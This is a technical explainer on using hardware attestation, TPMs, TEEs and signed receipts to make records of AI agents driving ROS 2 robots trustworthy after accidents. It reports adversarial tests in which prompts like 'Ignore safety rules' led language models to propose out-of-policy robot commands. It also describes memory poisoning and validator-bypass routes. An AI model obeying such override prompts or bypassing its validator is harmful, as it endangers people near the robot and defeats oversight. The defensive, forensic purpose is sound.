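# Hardware Attestation and Signed Receipts for AI Agents That Control Robots

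## From model output to motor command: what a record must prove

Hardware attestation lets a computer show another party which software it has loaded, using a signature from a key built into one of its chips. A signed receipt is a record of one action, with its inputs, authorisation and stated result, signed by the program that made it. Both techniques come from ordinary computing, where a bank's server can reject a connection from a machine that cannot show it is in a known good state. They matter for robots because AI agents (programs in which a language model or similar model chooses actions and calls tools to carry them out) can command machines heavy enough to injure people nearby. After an accident, the robot's owner, its manufacturer, the firm that runs the agent and their insurers may blame one another, and much of the evidence will be computer records that one of them kept.

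Few published systems combine attestation and receipts with a real robot. Much of the existing work is limited to simulations, software-only agents, or written proposals.

### One command, from request to wheels

Suppose a worker asks a warehouse robot, built from ordinary parts, to fetch the pallet in aisle 7. A program on the robot sends the request, a camera image and the robot's position to a language model in a data centre. The model outputs text that includes a tool call, which names a function offered by the robot's software and gives the values to use, such as "drive to aisle 7, no faster than 1 metre per second".

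The robot runs ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, version 2), open-source software through which a robot's programs exchange messages. Its navigator program plans a path and sends a velocity command perhaps twenty times a second. Each command gives a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The controller, the onboard computer that turns accepted commands into motor signals, calculates the speed of each wheel. If the robot has two driven wheels a distance d apart, the left wheel needs a speed of v − ωd/2 and the right wheel v + ωd/2. With v = 0.8 metres per second, ω = 0.2 radians per second and d = 0.6 metres, the left wheel turns at 0.74 metres per second and the right at 0.86, so the robot curves gently to the left.

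At 20 velocity commands per second, a thirty-second drive takes 600 commands. The worker authorised only one errand, and the model issued only one tool call. The model's log therefore has one line for the drive, while the controller's log has hundreds. Neither log alone connects the errand to the wheel speeds at the moment of a collision.

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019; draft last revised in 2021), one of the ROS 2 project's design documents, lists the people and systems that may command a robot. One entry is a cloud service that sends commands automatically, such as a motion-planning service. An AI agent fits the same entry. Unlike a motion planner, which works from maps and positions, an agent also reads free text, some of which strangers may have written.

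### Five questions for an investigator

Suppose the robot hits someone on the way to aisle 7. An investigator with nothing but the records would want to know five things.

1. Who authorised the action?
2. Were the sensor data true?
3. Which software chose the command?
4. Did the controller receive that same command?
5. What did the robot then do?

The worker's request does not prove authorisation, because the worker did not personally permit the agent to drive at 0.8 metres per second past a colleague. The agent acts on delegated authority, typically a digital token that traces back to a person or company. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 standards, laws, papers and products for identifying agents. They argue that permission should shrink each time one program passes it to another, and they found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several such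 steps. They also cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are long passwords that programs present to a service. A log entry made under a shared key shows only that one of the programs sharing the key acted.

Moulard and colleagues give an example of false sensor data causing harm without an AI agent. A robot follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them. A malicious tracking program reports that the person is very far away, and the robot accelerates into them. Every command is the correct response to a false input, so even a perfect record of the commands would contain nothing unusual. A dirty lens could have the same effect without an attacker.

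When the software is an AI agent, "which software" can refer to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the set of tools the model may call, or the particular process running on a particular machine. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish these because two deployments of the same weights can behave differently under different prompts. They also point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that identifies an agent doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. For the same reason, an investigator who has identified the software can't count on getting the same tool call by running it again.

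A command passes from the model to the motors through an internet connection, the robot's internal message channels and several programs. In their threat model, Moulard and colleagues score each threat from 1 to 3 on five scales, such as damage and ease of exploitation. Altering a message between the robot's components scores 15 out of 15, as does writing to a channel without permission. Their remedies are to sign or encrypt the messages. Messages can also be lost, so they prefer commands of the form "go to this point" over "move at this speed", because a robot that loses contact while following a speed command may keep going.

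A record of a motor signal does not prove that the robot moved as commanded, because wheels can slip and loads can shift. ROS 2 robots also usually keep their joint limits in a file on the robot's ordinary disk, and anyone who edits that file can change what the same command does. The controller can log wheel sensor readings as evidence of the motion, but like any sensor data, those readings may be false.

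### Hashes, signatures, ledgers, and the trouble with a self-report

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a function computes from a file or message of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one digit of the velocity command produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who kept only the hash of a command can therefore check later whether a copy of the command matches the original.

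A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the hash of a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or chip.

A ledger is an append-only record in which a reader can detect the removal or alteration of an entry. The usual construction is a chain of hashes. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", each entry stores

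h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ entry n )

and so depends on all the entries before it. Someone who edits entry 40 of the robot's log changes h(40) and every later value. There is a catch, however. The keeper of the log can edit entry 40 and then recompute the rest of the chain, which takes a computer almost no time. The edit shows only if somebody outside the keeper's control holds a copy of one of the later values. A blockchain is one way to spread such copies around, and depositing a hash with a third party each night is a cheaper one.

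With these tools, the warehouse operator can already sign every tool call and log it in the chain. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) explains why this log is still a self-report. A signature proves that a certain key signed the record, but not what software held the key. If the operator had quietly replaced the audited model with a cheaper one, or switched off a safety filter, the altered software would hold the same key and produce equally valid signatures. It would also supply every field in the records it signed.

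Sokolov compares such a log to a logbook that a flight crew writes for itself. Investigators can trust a flight recorder without assuming that the crew is honest, because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. For a computer, the closest equivalent of that seal is a key stored in hardware that the operator cannot rewrite.

### What a TPM reports and what a TEE isolates

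The older piece of hardware is the TPM, or Trusted Platform Module. It is a security chip, or firmware acting as one, that stores measurements of loaded software and signs them. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the machine loaded. When the robot's computer starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before running that, and the chain can continue up to the navigator. Each hash goes into a register of the TPM that no program can simply overwrite. Intel's documentation gives the rule for updating it:

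new value = H( old value ‖ new measurement )

This is the same construction as the chained log. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, so altering any component produces a different value.

A quote is a statement of such measurements, signed by a key rooted in the hardware. To obtain one, the party checking the robot sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The checker then verifies that the signature leads back through certificates to a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one just sent (which rules out a replay of an old quote), and that the measurements match the expected values. This whole procedure is called attestation.

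A TPM does not inspect the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), the general description of attestation, notes that another component has to feed it the measurements. Switzerland's national cyber security authority, the NCSC, adds that the assurance lasts only until the machine loads some unknown software, which it regards as inevitable, and concludes that a TPM may not be worth the effort. That seems too harsh for robots, whose computers can run a much more fixed set of programs than an office laptop. But a robot can still lose this assurance after start-up. If an intruder exploits a bug in the navigator at noon, the measurement from that morning's start-up is still the hash of the genuine navigator, and the TPM will sign it again on request.

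A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed to keep its code and data out of reach of the host, meaning the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the operator. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment that provides some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use, or change the running code. Outsiders include the system's administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. Unlike a TEE, a typical TPM cannot run arbitrary programs, according to the same document. It guards keys and signs whatever it receives, with no assurance that the input is correct.

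A TPM in the warehouse's cloud server could show that the server started with the expected agent software. A TEE could run the agent, keep the signing key where only the agent's code can use it, and sign each tool call as the agent issues it. As long as the isolation holds, the administrator could not use the key to sign an invented entry.

Isolation does not make a program correct, though. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the technology does not protect a badly configured or vulnerable application inside the TEE. The paper also notes that the hardware hashes only the memory contents the host supplies at the start, so a program can later add memory that no measurement covers. The usual solution is to have each piece of code check the next before starting it. In October 2025, ANSSI knew of no cloud service that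 let a customer audit this full chain for a virtual machine, partly because the cloud provider supplies the first firmware. Customers with considerable expertise can build the chain on their own physical servers. A matching quote may therefore cover only the first layer, and an investigator has to check which layers were measured.

### The main kinds of TEE

Process enclaves, of which Intel SGX is the best known, isolate one part of a program. The protected part handles secrets, and the unprotected part handles files and the network. The small amount of protected code is easier to review, but developers have to either split their programs or wrap an entire program in a compatibility layer, which also needs review.

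Confidential virtual machines protect a complete virtual computer, with its own operating system, and encrypt each one's memory with a separate key. The main versions are Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. These machines run existing programs unchanged but require trusting far more code.

Confidential GPUs exist because large language models run mostly on graphics processors, which a TEE in the main processor can't protect. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) dates NVIDIA's support to its Hopper generation, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Blackwell and Rubin platforms. According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100, a Hopper chip, measures its own start-up, opens an encrypted session with its driver, which runs in a TEE on the main processor, and issues a signed report of its measurements.

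Arm TrustZone divides a processor into a normal and a secure world, and is common in the small Arm computers in phones and many robots. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its analysis because it does not by itself measure the code in the secure world and attest it to a remote party. A device maker who wants these functions has to add them.

In the warehouse robot's chain, the strongest evidence is available for the language model, the step furthest from the wheels. ANSSI notes that processor makers now restrict their confidential-computing extensions to server chips. The language model can therefore run in a TEE that supports remote attestation, while the robot's own computer will more often have a TPM, TrustZone or neither.

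### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334, an informational document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, such as a quote. The verifier is the party or service that checks this evidence against expected measurements and the hardware maker's endorsements, then reports the result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to accept a command. One organisation may fill more than one role, but if the verifier belongs to the operator, the result again depends largely on the operator's own word, which attestation is meant to avoid.

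Birkholz and colleagues describe a use case very close to the warehouse, in which dangerous equipment on a network, such as a chemical plant or a power grid, accepts commands only from requesters that pass attestation. The attester is the program requesting control of the equipment, and the relying party is the device attached to the equipment. In the running example, the agent in the data centre is the attester and the robot is the relying party. The robot can forward the agent's quote to a verifier and wait for the answer, which the document calls the background-check model. Alternatively, the agent can obtain a signed result from the verifier beforehand and present it with its commands, like a passport. This second method suits a robot with a small computer and a patchy connection, but the result can be out of date by the time the agent sends a command.

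Passing attestation also does not grant permission. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would allow only laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Similarly, an attestation quote can show that a genuine chip loaded the expected agent software without showing that this agent may drive this robot. A separate record must show who authorised the task.

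The robot can also be an attester. RFC 9334 describes a pattern for devices made of several parts, in which each part produces its own evidence and one lead part collects it and passes it on. Its example is a large network router. A robot whose camera, navigation computer and motor controller each have a processor has much the same structure.

An investigator is a relying party who arrives after the event, and a nonce sent today cannot show what was running in March. Somebody must have challenged the machine at the time and kept the nonce with the quote. The chip must also have signed a hash of the particular command along with the measurements, because otherwise the record does not link the quote to the command. Even then, the timing is imprecise. The nonce proves that the chip signed the quote after the request, but the machine may have taken the measurements long before, and its state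 may change just after signing. Timestamps would help if the clock were trustworthy, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the host can set it.

### Who may be hostile

All of this is worth the trouble only against somebody, and the right equipment depends on whom.

An outside intruder who wants to move the robot or disrupt its work may get in through the network, a third-party component or a poorly protected administrator password. Signed messages and measured boot are reasonable defences here because the operator and the owner want to help the investigator and will keep honest records.

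The operator, who runs the agent and its servers, is a harder case. After an accident, the operator has a motive to rewrite the log and holds both the log and, without special hardware, the key. TEEs address this adversary most directly, but how well they do so is disputed. ANSSI judges them not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from real hardware.

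The robot's owner may be a different party with the same motive. The owner has physical access to the robot, along with tools and plenty of time. RFC 9334 requires in many cases that a device's owner be unable to extract its signing keys, but published positions on physical attacks differ. The Confidential Computing Consortium says confidential computing should resist eavesdropping on a memory bus, and excludes only long or invasive attacks on the chip. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. For a robot that spends years in its owner's warehouse, it is safer to assume that the hardware does not protect against physical attacks. The owner can also interfere without touching a chip, for example by putting tape over the camera.

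The agent itself can also be compromised. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, and how a compromised fellow agent or a malicious tool provider can subvert it. These attacks leave the agent's weights and program code unchanged. If the measurement covers only those, the quote will match, the signature on the receipt will be valid, and the robot will drive where the attacker wanted. The evidence of such a takeover lies in the inputs the agent read and the limits of its authority, so a record that omits them cannot show that it happened.

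Any of the first three can also stop the protected program, including just before it writes an entry. ANSSI and the Confidential Computing Consortium both exclude loss of service from what a TEE protects against. A gap in the log might therefore be due to sabotage or a flat battery. An engineer can partly address this by having the controller block movement until it has stored a receipt for the command, but then the robot stands still in the aisle whenever the recording system fails.

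## ROSClaw: an AI agent that drives ROS 2 robots and keeps its own log

ROSClaw is software that lets a language model operate a ROS 2 robot and logs each action the model proposes. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues described it in *ROSClaw* (March 2026) and reported tests on three real robots. They intended the log for comparing models and reviewing incidents, and do not claim that it would withstand a dishonest operator. The log is therefore a good example of the evidence an investigator would have without special hardware.

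### From a chat message to the robot

The system has four tiers. A person types a request into a user interface, such as a chat app or a web page. The request goes to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, which forwards it to a language model and converts the model's tool calls into a common format. The ROSClaw plugin supplies the tools, checks each call and writes the log. The bottom tier consists of the robot's own ROS 2 programs, including its navigator.

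Cardenas and colleagues call the plugin an executive layer because it sits between the model's decisions and the robot's movements. It has four parts: a list of tools, a component that puts sensor data into a standard form, a validator that allows or blocks each call, and the log. ROSClaw offers eight tools, including ones for publishing a message, sending a navigation goal and taking a camera image. A discovery program lists the robot's channels and functions, and ROSClaw adds this list to the model's system prompt. Once a different robot's ROS 2 software was running, the team took 10 to 15 minutes to configure ROSClaw for it.

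Approved commands can reach the robot by three routes. The fastest is ROS 2's own messaging on a local network, which adds less than 1 millisecond. The second goes through rosbridge, a server that translates web messages into ROS 2 messages, and adds 5 to 10 milliseconds. The comparisons between models used this route. The third is a direct internet connection using WebRTC, which adds 20 to 100 milliseconds. These delays are small next to the 1 to 3 seconds that a language model needs to respond, so the model can choose a destination but is too slow to steer around a person who steps into the aisle.

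A public code repository, PlaiPin's *RosClaw*, shows the same path from a messaging app to a robot and also offers users the chance to "lease" other people's robots. Its front page does not mention an audit log, and in May 2026 it listed no releases and announced a major redesign. What is known about the log therefore comes mainly from the paper. (A separate project, ros-claw's *ROSClaw*, shares the name.)

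### How the validator decides

OpenClaw lets a plugin attach a function, called a hook, that runs just before a tool call. ROSClaw uses this hook to apply two tests. The call must use a channel or function on an approved list, and a velocity command must stay within set limits:

‖v‖ ≤ v_max and |ω| ≤ ω_max

For the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, v_max was 1 metre per second and ω_max was 1.5 radians per second. The warehouse robot's command of 0.8 metres per second and 0.2 radians per second would pass. The validator would block a command of 1.5 metres per second and return the reason so that the model could try again. A person can also send an emergency stop that bypasses the model.

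The speed test covers only velocity commands that the model sends itself. For an errand such as "fetch the pallet in aisle 7", the model would more naturally send a navigation goal. ROSClaw then checks that the model is allowed to send goals and logs the call, and the navigator drives the robot. The 600 velocity commands of the thirty-second drive never pass through ROSClaw, so the robot's own software has to enforce the speed limit.

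A movement within the limits can still be unsafe. For example, a robot driving towards a person at 0.9 metres per second satisfies both inequalities. Cardenas and colleagues say that collision avoidance needs additional layers, and provide an optional check that blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 metres.

### Six fields in an audit entry

For each step, ROSClaw appends an entry of the form

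ℓ = (t, o, u, d, r, y)

The table fills in these fields for the warehouse errand.

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Step | The fourth step of the session |
| o | Observation given to the model | The robot's position and a view of the aisle |
| u | Proposed tool call | A navigation goal at the coordinates of aisle 7 |
| d | Decision | ALLOW |
| r | Reason for the decision | The approved list includes navigation goals |
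| y | Outcome | The navigator reports that the robot arrived |

For a blocked call, d is BLOCK and y is empty. These entries are useful because they record what the model tried to do, which would not appear in a log of the robot's movements.

The paper states that ROSClaw records the log entry before the validator's decision takes effect, so that blocked attempts remain in the log. But the outcome doesn't exist until the robot has finished moving, so ROSClaw must either complete the entry later or write it in two parts. The paper does not specify which. If the computer crashed during the drive, an investigator would need to know whether a missing outcome meant that the robot never started or that it moved but ROSClaw never recorded the outcome.

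The paper describes the log as append-only, but it mentions no signatures or hash chain. Without them, a reader cannot detect later edits, so the log is not a ledger in the sense of the previous section.

### Three robots and four models

Cardenas and colleagues tested ROSClaw on the TurtleBot3, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1, using four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On the TurtleBot3, each model attempted each of 40 tasks ten times. Twenty tasks had a definite goal, such as moving forward 1 metre, and ten were open to interpretation. The last ten were adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules", which tested how often a model would propose a call outside the policy. The other two robots ran each adversarial task five times.

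| Model | TurtleBot3 (100 prompts) | Go2 (50 prompts) | G1 (50 prompts) | Blocked calls per prompt, TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.21 |

Each percentage is the share of adversarial prompts that led to at least one blocked call. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude on the TurtleBot3 could be due to chance (p = 0.29), but the overall differences between models are too large for that. The models were early-2026 versions, and the paper presents the ranking as an illustration of the method.

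According to the paper, the validator blocked 100% of out-of-policy calls, including roughly 250 over 400 prompts on the TurtleBot3. The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the team scored the safety tasks from the validator's own decisions, so a bad call that the validator wrongly allowed would not have counted as out of policy. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable layer only in simulation and reported that it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions over 1,000 trials. A rate below 100% at least implies that the study counted misses separately from blocks.

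The open-ended tasks show why an investigator needs to know which model was in control. Four models were told to "shake and bake", an American phrase for hurrying up, with the same robot, tools and speed limits. Claude swung the TurtleBot3 from side to side and then drove it forward, GPT-5.2 rocked it back and forth without turning, Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama 4 moved it forward for one second.

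The system prompt may also affect how often the agent attempts calls that get blocked. When the team removed the numerical speed limits from the prompt but kept enforcing them, the share of adversarial prompts with a blocked call rose from 9% to 12% in ROSClaw with GPT-5.2. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%. The ROSA result is stronger evidence because the ROSClaw increase was only three percentage points.

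### What an investigator could learn from the log

If the machine that wrote the log can be trusted, the log can show whether the model made a dangerous request or the navigator carried out a reasonable goal badly. The team used it to diagnose failures and found, for example, that malformed values, such as text in a speed field, caused 38% of Llama 4's failures and 8% of Claude's. The trial logs also stored the model's name, settings and prompt version.

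Even an accurate log leaves some of the investigator's questions unanswered. None of the six fields identifies the person who made the request. A developer could add one that does, because a hook can receive the sender's account and whether that sender is the owner, according to OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation, *Tool call policy hooks*. The log also identifies the model only by name, not by a measurement of its weights. Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that a model's provider may handle system prompts or process outputs in undisclosed ways. For models that cannot read images, a second model turns each camera frame into a text description, so a mistake about what was in the aisle could come from either model.

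The log is also weak evidence of movement. The paper reports distance errors of 0.06 to 0.19 metres on simple tasks, but these figures are based on odometry, the robot's own estimate of how far it has travelled. Wheel slip can distort that estimate.

Other software on the same machine can also interfere with the record. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* states that hooks run inside OpenClaw's process, and a security notice, GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), adds that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code. Under the September rules, each plugin receives the original tool call, and OpenClaw uses the last rewritten version returned. Another plugin could therefore change the coordinates of aisle 7 while ROSClaw checked and logged the old ones. Even an ordinary bug could cause this, although no published test has tried it with ROSClaw.

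GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026) reports that in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.6, certain commands could skip the hook that runs before tool calls. ROSClaw relies on that hook for its checks, so a call that skipped it would bypass the validator and probably the log too. The advisory does not mention ROSClaw, however, and ROSClaw's tools may not have been reachable in this way.

An intruder or dishonest operator with full control of the machine doesn't need to exploit these gaps. They can switch off the validator, send a command, and delete the log entry or write a false one attributing the movement to the model. With no hash of the log stored elsewhere, the forged version would look exactly like a real one. Running the validator inside a TEE would prevent the administrator from tampering with it, as long as the isolation held. Commands sent to the robot by another path would still bypass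 the validator, unless the controller rejected any command without a valid signature.

### Certificates and encryption inside ROS 2

ROSClaw's paper does not discuss SROS 2, ROS 2's own protection for messages between a robot's programs. SROS 2 builds on the security standard for DDS (Data Distribution Service), the messaging system underneath ROS 2. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a paper on ROS 2's design, lists authentication, access control and encryption as SROS 2's main functions.

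To set it up, the operator creates a certificate authority, a key whose signatures all the robot's programs will trust. *SROS2* (2022) describes tools that then generate a key pair for each identity, sign its certificate and write a file of permissions. On the warehouse robot, the navigator's permissions would let it write to the velocity channel, but the camera program's would not. The tools encrypt all DDS traffic by default. A stranger's laptop on the warehouse network would have no certificate, so it could not read the robot's messages or send it commands.

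SROS 2 stores each identity in a "security enclave", which White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, describe as a directory of files containing the certificate, private key and permissions. It is unrelated to hardware enclaves such as Intel SGX. Several nodes, the units that make up a ROS 2 program, can run in one process and share an enclave. White and Arguedas warn that code in one node can then use permissions meant for another. With rosbridge, the identity on the robot's network would presumably belong to the rosbridge server, and SROS 2 could not identify the model or person behind a command.

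The cryptography is also better suited to protecting live messages than to settling disputes. The programs use signatures to authenticate each other, then encrypt their messages with symmetric keys, which the sender and receiver both hold. The receiver can detect tampering by anyone without the key, but it could have produced an equally valid message itself, so a saved copy doesn't prove to an outsider who sent it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that the protection starts only once a message enters the secured system, so a false sensor reading gets the same protection as a true one.

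### Copied keys and broken isolation

SROS 2 authenticates whoever holds a key, regardless of what code they are running. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) attacked example programs on ordinary computers. They used a compromised cryptographic library to recover keys and the plain text of messages that the programs treated as secure. They also replaced a program's credentials through an unprotected configuration file, and the DDS software did not detect the change. The security standard assumed that the operating system was sound, and nothing checked this while the robot was running.

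They recommended Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files before programs use them and adds the hashes to a TPM register. This extends measurement from the operating system to libraries and configuration files, so a remote party could detect a changed library.

More recent work suggests that keys are still only loosely tied to programs. In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, a paper from the 2025 ICRA robotics conference, Xia, Gao and Shi studied robots that run software from several parties. This is common, as 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used outside packages. They found that SROS 2 ties an enclave to a node's name, so any node with a suitable name can use a leaked enclave. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot restricted to public areas opened a door it had no permission to control, and a similar experiment succeeded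 with SROS 2 enabled. In a simulated self-driving car, false position messages on a shared channel shifted the car's estimate of its location.

The most important finding for accident investigators may be that a program reading a shared channel cannot tell which of the permitted programs sent a message. If both the navigator and a third-party package may write to the velocity channel, SROS 2 can block all other programs but cannot show which of the two drove the robot into a worker. To withdraw a leaked enclave, the operator must either wait for it to expire or replace the security files on every device and restart the nodes. Waiting may not be enough, since Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots regained permissions with expired enclaves.

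All of these experiments were simulations, and the attacker already controlled at least one node. Xia and colleagues reported the problems to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged and discussed them. The researchers propose tying each enclave to a specific node and authenticating the source of every message.

Neither change would show that the node's code is genuine. Wagner, Birnstill and Beyerer (2024) added TPM attestation to DDS security in *DDS Security+*, so that one program can check another's code across the network. They built it into a version of Fast DDS, a widely used DDS library, and measured the effect on performance. With this check, a program that had copied the navigator's key would also need to pass the check as the navigator's code.

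## An emulated-TPM experiment that binds an action to a measured machine

A robot's controller can reject commands that lack a valid signature, but a valid signature does not show what software used the key. Sokolov tested a possible remedy, output binding, in which a TPM signs a hash of an agent's recorded action together with the machine's measurements. The experiment ran entirely on one workstation, with an emulated TPM and no robot.

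### What the TPM signs

Anyone who requests a quote can add a few dozen bytes of their own, called qualifying data. The TPM does not interpret these bytes, but its signature covers them. Verifiers normally use the space for a nonce. Sokolov's program also puts in a hash of the outcome that the agent recorded. If o is the recorded outcome, n is the nonce and P is a hash of the selected registers, the construction is

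q = H(o) ‖ n

quote = Sign( P ‖ q )

The TPM signs with its attestation key, a private key that should never leave a real chip. A program could also hash the two parts of q together, but then the verifier could not tell which part was wrong.

If the warehouse robot's navigator sends the command v = 0.8 metres per second and ω = 0.2 radians per second, the recorded outcome o might be the line "v = 0.8, ω = 0.2, accepted by controller". The verifier sends a new nonce, the program that keeps the record computes H(o), and the TPM signs q along with P. The verifier checks that the signature matches the TPM's public key and that P has the value expected for the approved software. It then computes H(o) from the record itself, adds the nonce it sent, and compares the result with q.

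If someone later changes 0.8 to 0.5 in the record to make the robot look slower than it was, the hash changes and the comparison fails. But the TPM signs whatever qualifying data it receives, so an operator who still controls the machine could request another quote for the edited record and reuse the old nonce. To prevent this, the verifier has to accept only one quote per nonce and keep that quote where the operator can't replace it.

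Sokolov's preprint describes a hash of the outcome, while a later account, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), describes one of the whole record. Hashing the whole record is safer for a robot, because if q covered only the speeds, the operator could change the name of the person who authorised the errand and still present the old quote.

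Intel SGX reports already have a field for output binding, as Sokolov acknowledges. The new part is applying output binding to a record of an agent's action and combining the result with a verdict on whether the action was authorised.

### Four cases and their verdicts

Sokolov simulated a start-up that filled registers 0 to 3 of the software TPM. Register 3 held a digest standing for the model, so changing the model would change P. A small program acted as the verifier and checked four cases.

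| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing, and the nonce was fresh | Attested |
| Changed model | A different digest went into register 3 | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The quote from the good state answered a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A different outcome accompanied the quote from the good state | Rejected |

The quote for the changed model has a valid signature because the TPM correctly reported a machine in the wrong state. Only the comparison with the expected register values reveals the change. The replayed quote and the forged outcome both leave P unchanged but fail the check on q, because the replay contains an old nonce and the forgery has a different hash. On the robot, an operator would forge an outcome by handing over a record of 0.5 metres per second with the quote for 0.8.

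### Authorised but contested

Sokolov gives each action two verdicts, one on authorisation and one on the platform, meaning the machine and its software. The record and the operator's policy determine whether the action is authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is incomplete, indeterminate. The quote determines whether the platform is attested, contested or expired. The two verdicts can combine in nine ways.

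Keeping the two verdicts separate prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on the other. For example, if an unmodified agent on a genuine machine drives the robot at 1.5 metres per second when the worker's errand allowed only 1, the platform is attested but the action is unauthorised. A single "valid" label would mislead an investigator.

"Authorised but contested" is the most informative failure because the record on its own would look perfect, with the worker's permission present, the speed within the limit and a valid signature. But the operator has replaced the audited model it promised to run with a cheaper one, so the registers no longer match. A contested quote is positive evidence that the machine differed from the operator's description, whereas a missing quote could be due to a flat battery or a lost connection.

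It does not show why, however. An ordinary software update would give the same verdict if nobody had told the verifier about it. The individual register values can help narrow down the cause. If registers 0 to 2 match and register 3 does not, the investigator should ask about the model before suspecting the operating system.

The experiment covered only three of the nine combinations. Sokolov built the test record with the action always authorised and varied only the state of the platform.

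### What the emulator could not test

The experiment used swtpm, a software TPM that keeps its keys in the ordinary memory and files of the computer it runs on. Whoever controls that computer can copy the attestation key and sign any measurements they like. The experiment therefore shows that the messages and checks work together, but not that they would stop a dishonest operator, which is the reason for using hardware.

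The action record was also synthetic, and the model digest was a labelled value, not a hash of a model's weights. The verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the register values, but not the manufacturer's certificates, which it would need to distinguish a genuine chip from an emulator.

Sokolov planned a test with a real STMicroelectronics TPM at an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) event in July 2026. The draft on composing action records with attestation, revised on 31 August, still reports results only from the emulator. It is an individual submission, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

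The August draft is also more cautious about what a real chip would add. Sokolov writes that binding does not turn a self-reported outcome into an independently observed fact. If the recording program writes "robot stopped" while the robot is still rolling, the TPM will sign the hash of that false statement. The experiment did not attest the key that signs the action records, so an investigator would need evidence that the key belonged to the measured recording program before trusting it.

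### Why running the model again is a poor check

Running the attested model again on the same request and camera image may produce a different tool call, even if everyone has been honest. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early in the reply can change the tool call.

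Output binding still works here because the hash covers the recorded outcome, however the model arrived at it. But the evidence is weaker than a reproducible calculation would be. According to Sokolov, the quote ties this outcome to this attested machine but doesn't show that the model could produce only this outcome from that input.

A rerun would be meaningful only if the machine had recorded the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the reply began. The generator's seed is enough only if the software resets the generator before each reply and uses a fixed algorithm. Even then, rounding can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and a different order of addition can change which of two almost equally likely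 tokens is chosen. The investigator would therefore need the same numerical software, and probably the same type of processor.

An operator could therefore request ten replies and record only the one that looks most careful, unless the measured software itself logs every reply. Sokolov's experiment used a fixed outcome and did not test any of these problems.

### The nonce that Veraison did not compare

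The small verifier program in the first experiment compared the nonce correctly. Sokolov then repeated the work with Veraison, an open-source verifier that began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that two of Veraison's procedures for checking TPM quotes omit this comparison.

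The repeat, on 27 and 28 June 2026, used a slightly different construction. The software TPM recorded the hash of the outcome in register 4, and the qualifying data held only the nonce:

register 4 = H( 0 ‖ H(o) )

q = n

Here 0 is the register's empty starting value. The quote covers register 4, so a changed outcome again produces a different P. Veraison returned "affirming" for the good state and "contraindicated" both for a changed outcome and for a quote with one altered byte.

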